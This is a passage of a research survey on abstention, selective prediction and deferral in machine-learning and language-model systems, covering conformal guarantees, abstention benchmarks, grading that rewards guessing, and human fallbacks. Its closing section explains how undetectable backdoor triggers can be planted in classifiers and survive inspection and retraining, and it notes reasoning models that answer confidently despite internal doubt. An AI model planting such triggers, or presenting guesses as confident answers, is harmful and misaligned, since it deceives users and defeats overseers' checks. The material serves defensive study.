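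Such a proof works for the joint error but not for the selective error (section 4). The two errors differed in tests on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. With a 10% limit on the joint error and 3,200 calibration questions, Google's Gemini Pro abstained on 11% of questions and had a joint error of 6.5% when it used the agreement score. With a score based on the probability of the answer's words, it abstained on 22% and had a joint error of 8.4%. Dividing each joint error by the share of questions answered gives selective errors of about 7% and 11%, so the second system met its limit even though more than a tenth of its answers were wrong. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

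All these error rates depend on how the answers are judged. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a standard measure of word overlap misjudged 45 of them, while a language model misjudged 4. By the same conformal argument, they conclude that the true error rate is on average at most 5 percentage points above the measured one. A measured rate of 6.5% could thus mean a true rate of up to 11.5%, which is over the limit.

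Checking for agreement also cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer eleven times on 8% of calibration questions, it must abstain on everything to meet a 5% error limit. The guarantee covers only questions like those used for calibration. When the questions changed from SQuAD to news articles in section 6, Liu and colleagues' method issued no certificate. A conformal test can flag unusual prompts, including malicious ones, but it does not limit how many it misses (section 3).

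### Removing claims instead of whole answers

*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) points out that conformal abstention doesn't change the model's answer, only whether it is given. Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful sentence also discards the useful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead split the answer into claims, score each one and delete those below a threshold.

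Each of 99 calibration prompts has a lowest threshold at which every remaining claim in its answer is correct. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold for new answers is the 90th smallest of these 99 values. By the usual ranking argument, the claims left in a new answer are then all correct with probability at least 90%.

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so the guarantee, like a limit on joint error, may not hold among the answers that still contain claims. If the guarantee permits ten failures in 100 answers and the method empties 40 of them, all ten failures could be among the other 60, a failure rate of about 17%. Deleting claims also works better for a biography than for a proof, where a later step may make no sense without an earlier one.

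### How often models abstain unaided

Most people use language models without any such wrapper. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models abstain by themselves, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out something essential, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers made unanswerable maths problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

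The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Saying "I don't know", pointing out a false premise and asking for a missing detail all counted as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set with missing details. It was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

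Surprisingly, models trained to reason at length before answering had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer increased its accuracy but left its recall the same or lower. The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that such models represent internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model, with no significant increase in needless abstentions.

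These models are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found some of the same patterns in newer ones. It gave six models 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image, to test whether they would decline when they should. Abstention rates ranged from 9% to 39%. The models abstained on 41% of the instructions that mentioned a missing object but on fewer than 3% of those that could have referred to several objects. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size again had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning reduced it.

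Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both included an option to abstain. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases, and the only statistically significant ones, were for ChatGPT Astra (from 63% to 74%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36% to 47%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol almost never abstained on either version. All the models used high reasoning effort, yet Astra abstained on most questions, so reasoning does not inevitably produce a strong tendency to answer. No expert checked the questions, and some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

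Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false if the correct answer was among the options. But a model may abstain because it doesn't know which option is correct, and judging by their figures, ChatGPT Astra often seems to have done so. When the correct answer was available, Astra was right on about 92% of the questions it answered, compared with about 58% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol.

### Grading that rewards guessing

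*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to the way developers grade models. Hallucinations begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

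Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. This is Chow's rule from section 4 with an abstention cost of 1 − t. Because the question states the target, one model can behave well at every level of caution, and testers can check whether its error rate falls as the target rises.

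The Arctic questions show how much the grading matters. The table gives approximate results for the version that included the correct answer among the options, calculated from Wilcox and colleagues' figures. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57% | 42% | 0% | 57 | 15 |
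| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55% | 38% | 6% | 55 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 45 | 26 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 21% | 48% | 31 | 10 |

The penalty reverses the order of the first four models. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half the questions and still came last, so abstaining often is not enough to score well under the penalty. The models were not told about any penalty and might have answered differently if they had been.

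Benchmark scores affect a model only if developers train or select for them. Some evidence suggests that rewards in training do affect how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its stages of training and found that abstention fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" on maths problems. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

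One objection is that grading is only one of several causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their judgements can encourage falsehoods regardless of what benchmarks reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that such training can reward confidence whether or not the answer is correct, and that using language models as graders makes this worse. A penalty for wrong answers does not help if the grader marks a fluent but false answer as correct.

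Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises a theorem that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use. The two claims are compatible because a program can avoid false answers without giving every true one.

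The penalty helps only if the model can identify its doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after reinforcement learning. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories, since a biography can contain one small mistake or ten serious ones, and a question can be ambiguous in ways that only the user could resolve. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) restate the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

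### Certifying abstention as tasks change

Better incentives might produce models that abstain more sensibly, but they provide no certificate. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) try to keep a certificate valid while a model's task changes. To avoid judging free text, they have the model choose from a numbered list, for example to sort customers' messages, and read the probability it gives each number.

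Their system estimates the risk of error from how evenly the probabilities are spread, the number of options and, for the smaller model, whether reordering the options changes the choice. It then certifies a threshold on this risk score with Learn then Test, the method from section 4. A novelty detector compares each input with data from known tasks, and if the input matches one, the system applies that task's threshold. Unknown inputs get the stricter of two certified thresholds, as does every input after a monitor detects a shift. When labelled data from a new task arrive, the system retrains the model, keeps the update only if accuracy on the new task improves significantly without much loss on old ones, and certifies a new threshold.

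The certificate holds for known tasks, but for new ones Saeed and colleagues could only measure how often the selective error exceeded the limit. They tested two small open models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine kinds of shifted data with three training runs each. The table shows the results for a 10% limit.

| Rule for answering | 0.6B: inputs answered | 0.6B: tests over the limit | 4B: inputs answered | 4B: tests over the limit |
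|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, certified threshold | 43% | 15 of 27 | 56% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned risk score, single threshold | 38% | 5 of 27 | 56% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 4 of 27 | 60% | 6 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction set with one option | 54% | 14 of 27 | 74% | 9 of 27 |

Most of the benefit came from the learned risk score. Sorting inputs by novelty changed little, and on the larger model the full system exceeded the limit more often than the simpler one. With a 5% limit, it abstained on nearly all shifted inputs. When the researchers removed the correct option from a list, it abstained only about 40% of the time.

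Monitoring worked better but required more than one kind of test. When only the mix of correct answers changed, monitors based on confidence or novelty detected at most 1% of shifts, because each input still resembled earlier ones. A test that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, typically after about 36 inputs.

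Retraining did not always make a certificate possible. On a task with 77 kinds of banking request, retraining raised the smaller model's accuracy from about 19% to 55%, but the system still abstained on every request. On another new task, the system answered 45% of inputs with a selective error of 4.5%, but the error on the original tasks rose to 11.6%, over the limit, after recertification with only 160 labelled examples.

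### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models instead of calibration data. The method is meant for harmful outputs that nobody could recognise by inspection, such as text with a hidden message. It requires k models that can each compute the probability of any given output. The user assumes that some number s of them are safe, but need not know which.

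In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it / average of all k probabilities

The method abstains if it accepts no output in R rounds. Suppose there are five models and s is 3. One model has been tampered with and produces a certain harmful output half the time, while each of the others produces it once in 10,000 times. The method draws this output in about 10% of rounds but accepts it only about once in 1,000 draws, so it returns the output in about 0.01% of rounds. When the method draws an ordinary answer that all five models are equally likely to produce, it always accepts it.

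The probability of giving a particular output in one round is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is no higher than the average over the s safest models, so the total risk is at most R times the average risk of those models. The bound holds for every prompt, including one written by an attacker, and doesn't require the prompt to resemble earlier ones. But it depends on s. If s were 3 but only two of the five models were safe, and the other three each produced the harmful output half the time, the method would give that output in about 17% of rounds. Models trained on similar data may well fail together. Saeed and colleagues cite earlier work in which two kinds of language-model judge made mistakes on the same items.

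The safe models also have to overlap in what they write. If each round has a 20% chance of producing an accepted output, the method abstains about 11% of the time after ten rounds, but if the chance is 1%, it abstains about 90% of the time. This is a serious problem for long free text, because two models can agree on all the facts and still assign almost no probability to each other's exact wording.

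## What happens after a system declines to answer

The guarantees described so far treat an abstention as harmless or, like Chow's rule, assign it a fixed penalty. The actual harm depends on what happens next. If a radiologist would otherwise have read every scan, the hospital has a safe default, and an abstention returns the case to normal care. A self-driving car is already moving when its detector fires, so engineers have to build a safe default. Delay can also cause harm. A patient with severe pneumonia needs antibiotics quickly, and a system that leaves the case in an overnight queue may do more harm than one that gives a doubtful answer immediately.

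### Fallbacks for machines

Stopping, the obvious default for a vehicle, is not always safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency routes in an earthquake, flood or fire.

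*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a robot controller that prepares its fallback in advance. The robot normally plans its movements using an estimate of its full state, such as its position and speed. When a monitor flags the estimate as unreliable, the robot switches to a fallback policy that uses only the measurements that are still reliable. For instance, a drone that loses its camera-based position might still have a reliable altimeter. The design relies on recovery sets, regions where a recovery policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely without the missing information.

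The method also restricts the robot's normal movements so that the fallback is always feasible, which may rule out some efficient routes even when nothing is wrong. The fallback starts only when the monitor raises an alarm, so if the monitor misses the failure, the robot keeps relying on the bad estimate.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) adds a way to resume work after a false alarm. A small language model compares each observation with the robot's past experience. If it flags an anomaly, the robot enters a state from which it can carry out a recovery plan or continue its task, while a slower model assesses the danger. The first check can use a model with only 120 million parameters, and it detected anomalies better than much larger models, such as GPT-4, did by reasoning step by step.

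A fallback can create new hazards. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a burning roof, which a robot should avoid even though its measurements of its own state do not include the fire. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single sensor or timing failure can disable several safeguards, so engineers need to test them together as well as separately. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on language models typically lack both a certified operating region and a verified fallback policy for use outside it.

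### Learning to defer

When the default is a person, the system should take into account how well that person is likely to do. A confidence threshold compares the model with a fixed standard. Learning to defer, which *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced, compares it with the person who would take over. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises total error. The system defers an input x when

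Pr(the person is right on x) ≥ Pr(the model's preferred label is right on x)

If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 65% chance, the model should answer, although a fixed 80% threshold would make it abstain.

The system has to learn these probabilities from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. Mou and colleagues build on a method from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), in which the network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training raises the output for the correct label on every example and the "defer" output on examples that the person got right. The network defers when "defer" has the highest output. In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly*, learning to defer was more accurate than ordinary rejection at every deferral rate.

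Deferral can increase the total number of errors if people are also worse on unfamiliar cases. In the example in section 1, the classifier made 680 mistakes on 10,000 scans without a detector. With one, it made 271 mistakes and deferred 450 familiar and 800 unfamiliar scans to radiologists. Suppose the radiologists misread 4% of the familiar scans and 55% of the unfamiliar ones, perhaps because the disease is new to them too. They would make 18 + 440 = 458 mistakes, bringing the total to 729. The system's joint error would fall from 6.8% to 2.7%, but 49 more patients would get a wrong result. Deferral would reduce the total only if the radiologists misread fewer than about 49% of the unfamiliar scans.

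With these error rates, the system would never defer under the rule above. But to estimate how often radiologists misread unfamiliar scans, the hospital needs labelled examples, which it usually lacks.

People's error rates also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system uses the person's recent record to decide when to defer. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed an exaggerated version of a measured fatigue pattern. The model and radiologist together reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.792 under ordinary learning to defer.

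In a separate test on photographs, withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue, and feedback mattered more when the person did not follow that pattern. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it receives no evidence of when the radiologist has recovered.

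### Review workload

Suppose a service handles a million cases a day, nearly all of them familiar. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate sends about 50,000 familiar cases to reviewers every day. At two minutes each, these needless reviews would take more than 200 people a full eight-hour shift.

Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce needless reviews to about 1,000 a day, but it would also raise the miss rate from 9% to 54%, assuming the normally distributed scores from section 3. A minimum answer rate also limits the queue, but only by making the system answer cases it would otherwise defer.

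The workload can also jump without warning. In section 3, a drift of one standard deviation raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 26%, which would mean about 260,000 needless reviews a day. Waymo had a similar problem during the power cut, when many cars needed confirmation at once. A review team large enough for an average day may be too small when a shift occurs.

How much work the system saves also depends on where it fits into the workflow. In their review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière found that using AI to triage scans consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. But replacing the second of two human readers with AI may simply shift work to the people who settle disagreements.

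### How people respond to abstention

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people handle a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a preregistered study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have any combination of three causes, each with its own treatment. An AI system gave a separate prediction for each cause. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so they made the system withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. In place of each withheld prediction, the clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

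The table shows the clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed many more needed treatments. They had all confirmed that they understood a withheld prediction was not evidence either way, but they may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or they may have thought more readily of the conditions whose predictions they could see. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too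 small to test this difference properly. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

The effect of a deferral message seems to depend on the setting. In an experiment with conservation data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people performed significantly better when they knew the system had deferred but could not see its prediction. That task had only one prediction to hide, while the clinicians saw some predictions but not others.

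Abstention can also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 455 participants each made eight personal-finance decisions. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. The AI withheld advice from one group on two randomly selected decisions and gave the other group advice every time. Both groups then received the same kind of sound advice on the last two decisions, which served as the test.

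Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, acceptance of this advice was 53.3% for those who had experienced abstention and 38.2% for those who had not. Among the other participants, it was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed between these two kinds of participant by a statistically significant amount. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers had been.

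Abstention seems to have kept the confident participants from losing interest. On questions they had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. These participants also reported less mental effort with abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues propose this as the explanation, but estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

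The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the results do not show whether abstention would also make confident people accept more bad advice. The participants were online volunteers in a 15-minute session, and professionals who use a system for months may respond differently.

### Unequal rejection

A system may abstain much more often for some groups than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that models tend to be less certain about groups that are underrepresented in their data, so abstention can amplify existing disparities. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that all groups have the same answer rate at every confidence threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership.

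Abstention can also make the answers a group does receive less reliable. Suppose a classifier makes 45 errors on 900 scans from a majority group and 20 errors on 100 scans from a minority group. With a confidence threshold, it might answer 800 majority scans with 8 errors and 40 minority scans with 10 errors. The error rate on answered scans falls from 6.5% to 2.1% overall and from 5% to 1% for the majority, but it rises from 20% to 25% for the minority, and 60 of the minority's 100 scans get no answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) warns that this kind of failure is easy to overlook because the average improves. It also reports that abstention can work well for models that are equally accurate across groups before abstaining.

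Abstention rates can vary with some characteristics and not others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict students' performance. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the rate was 19–22% for every gender category but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. By the paper's standard, this isn't unfair, because no group had more abstentions than the difficulty of its cases would explain. A developer could equalise the rates with a separate threshold for each age group, though certifying each threshold would take more labelled data.

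A system may also defer some kinds of case more often than others. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested models that outline liver tumours on scans. When one model deferred the 30% of cases it was least confident about, complete failures fell from 28.8% of all cases to 7.2% of those it kept. But two-thirds of the deferred cases had a tumour volume below 5 millilitres. The improvement therefore applies mainly to larger tumours, and doctors still have to find many of the small ones.

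### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

An agent that acts over time can defer by asking a person what to do. This is especially valuable when mistakes are irreversible, because the agent then cannot safely learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives one input in each of T rounds and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

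The agent must be able to apply what it learns from one input to similar ones. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

For example, suppose L is 0.02 per millimetre and the mentor has shown how to treat a patient with a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray. Using the same treatment for a 3.1 mm spot then changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

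This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range has 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action that gives no information about the others. A wrong action adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk. But an agent that asks only 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 80,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

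Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, as defined in section 8, or a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. Their algorithm has two parts:

1. A standard online-learning method proposes an action by giving a weight to each possible mentor policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weight of policies that predicted a different action.
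2. The agent checks how far the current input is from the closest stored input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If the distance is more than ε, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.

The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the added risk from each one to L × ε. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller ε, so the risk per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes grows.

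Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalise this approach. For inputs described by n numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help are at most of order

T^(−1/(2n+2))

Both therefore approach zero as T grows. In the 2024 version, the regret fell slightly faster, like T^(−1/(2n+1)), but the share of questions fell much more slowly, like T^(−1/(4n+2)).

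The 2025 paper also covers agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Suppose one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from wherever it ends up, so an agent that made the wrong choice could still count as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per round also approaches zero.

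The bounds fall very slowly when inputs are complex. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the formula gives a question in about 3% of rounds. With n = 10, the rate is about 53%, and reducing it to 1% would take 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor makes dangerous mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The agent has to measure distances between inputs perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. If it measured them wrongly, it could treat a new kind of input as familiar and act without asking.

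## Whether detection with abstention is a usable standard between average-case and worst-case

An average-case standard permits any failure that is rare enough under P, while a worst-case standard permits no failures. A standard based on detection with abstention would fall between them. It would require the system to act wrongly on only a small share of inputs, whatever inputs arrive, and to abstain rarely on ordinary ones. This standard is usable when a system works in a declared domain and its individual mistakes do limited harm. It gives much less protection against adversaries, single catastrophic failures, and models that behave well only during tests.

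### The standard stated exactly

The standard has two conditions:

joint error on Q ≤ ε, for every deployment distribution Q

rejection rate on P ≤ r

In PQ learning, Goldwasser and colleagues limit the sum of the same two rates. The first condition makes the standard stronger than an average-case one. The classifier that misreads every patient with a metal implant can meet a 2% limit on P, but it violates this condition because Q may be the specialist clinic in section 5. It would have to abstain on these patients to meet the standard.

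The standard is weaker than a worst-case one because it allows the system to abstain on difficult inputs and to be wrong in a share ε of its actions. The repeated-error attack in section 7 can make the second allowance worthless. A deterministic system that is fixed in advance can meet the standard only by never acting wrongly.

A standard can allow a few errors in three ways. The system can see a batch of inputs from Q before deciding where to abstain, as in PQ learning. It can randomize its responses, as in consensus sampling, so that even the worst input has only a small probability of a bad output. Or the standard can cover fewer distributions. For example, if no input is more than ten times as common under Q as under P, then by the composition inequality a joint error of 0.1% on P guarantees at most 1% on Q, even without a detector. This last option excludes inputs that P never produces.

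### What a team needs before relying on it

The table compares a hospital's scan classifier with an AI agent that carries out all kinds of tasks on a computer.

| Requirement | Scan classifier | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| A reference distribution to sample from | Past patients | Hard to define, since tasks vary widely and keep changing |
| Bad behaviour that testers can recognise | Usually, from biopsies and follow-up | Not if harm looks like success |
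| A bounded miss rate | Only for kinds of scan already collected | Only for kinds of failure already collected |
| A safe default | A radiologist reads the scan | Stopping halfway may do harm |
| Tolerance of a few failures | Often, since each error affects one patient | Not if one action could be catastrophic |

The second requirement is easy to overlook. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault with several cameras. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the cameras, the pictures stay the same. A tester who judges the security system by those pictures would record the theft as a success, and the certified error rate would be too low no matter how many tests they ran.

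### Failures too rare to find by testing

A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has an error rate of 0.01%, far below the limits in earlier sections. Over a billion uses, it fails about 100,000 times. That might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for drug doses.

If n tests produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, by the binomial calculation in section 1. Patel and Jung state that a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 independent tests. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests, and one in a billion requires about 3 billion. By comparison, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of tests by only 2.3.

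The system may therefore fail many times in use even after a perfect test. If a hospital tests 3,000 scans without an error and then processes 3 million, the system could still make about 3,000 errors. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the hospital would want the chance of any failure to be small. Keeping that chance below 1% over a billion uses requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, and demonstrating that rate would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

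A detector can reduce the number of failures, but it does not make them easier to measure. Suppose a system fails on one in 10,000 inputs, and a detector catches 99% of those. A billion uses then lead to 1,000 failures instead of 100,000. To confirm the 99%, engineers would need to test the detector on 299 inputs that make the system fail, and it would have to catch them all. Finding that many would mean examining about 3 million inputs, roughly the number needed to test the combined system directly.

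Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that failures too rare to appear in a random sample can become much more likely when the distribution shifts. He argues that examining a model's internals is a more promising way to estimate the probability of such failures than running the model on more inputs. His team's experiments used small language models with one to four layers.

### Arguments for and against the standard

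Supporters can cite theorems showing that PQ learning meets the standard for every Q when the labelling rule belongs to a sufficiently simple class, and that the sequential learners in section 8 tolerate planted inputs that arrive one at a time. No comparable theorem covers a classifier that must answer every input, because the training data may not determine the correct answer. Abstention also makes some failures less harmful. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the detector flags its images, the staff have more work but are warned that something has changed. Without a detector, the classifier might misread the images with no warning.

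Another argument for this standard is that worst-case guarantees are rarely available for large networks. The certificates in section 9 cover only small changes to images that the system already handles correctly. An engineer who rejects everything weaker than a worst-case guarantee may end up with only an average-case one.

The main objection is that adversaries concentrate on inputs the detector misses, as the adaptive attacks in section 9 did. A large neural network with a fixed detector therefore usually fails to keep its error rate small for every test distribution Q, and the standard is useful only if the operator controls who may submit inputs.

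The other objection is that a limit on the share of failures treats a misspelt name and a lethal dose alike. It also does not restrict when failures happen. If many copies of one model react to the same rare event, such as a power cut, a year's permitted failures could all occur in one afternoon. Supporters can partly answer this by setting separate limits for serious failures, but as the arithmetic above shows, such limits quickly become impossible to test.

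### A model with a hidden trigger

Two thought experiments show how a system can pass every test in this approach and still be dangerous. In the first, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that the company can hide a trigger in the classifier. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount they ask for, that guarantees approval.

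One way to alter a loan classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. It approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise makes the same decision as the original classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application that the two classifiers treat differently. This holds if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do.

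An inspector who reads the network's weights might still notice the signature check. A second construction prevents this, though it works only for certain simple networks with random weights in their first layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting weights from weights trained without tampering.

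The bank's measurements on ordinary applications would all be correct, and the classifier's certified error rate on P is valid. Triggered applications are so rare under P that a test sample will almost never contain one. But if every applicant in Q has bought the trigger and should be refused, the classifier gets all of them wrong. A novelty detector is unlikely to help, because a loan request with unusual last digits still looks much like an ordinary one.

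Further training may not remove the trigger either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change it. Adding random noise to each input can disable triggers that depend on changes smaller than the noise. But if the company knows how much noise the bank will add, it can design a trigger that needs a larger change.

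These results concern a bank that inspects the model before use. Recognising a triggered application when it arrives may be easier, because the bank then has the trigger in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest classifier from a known class.
2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
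3. The attacker chooses another classifier from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the honest one on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A defender receives either the honest classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to tell which.

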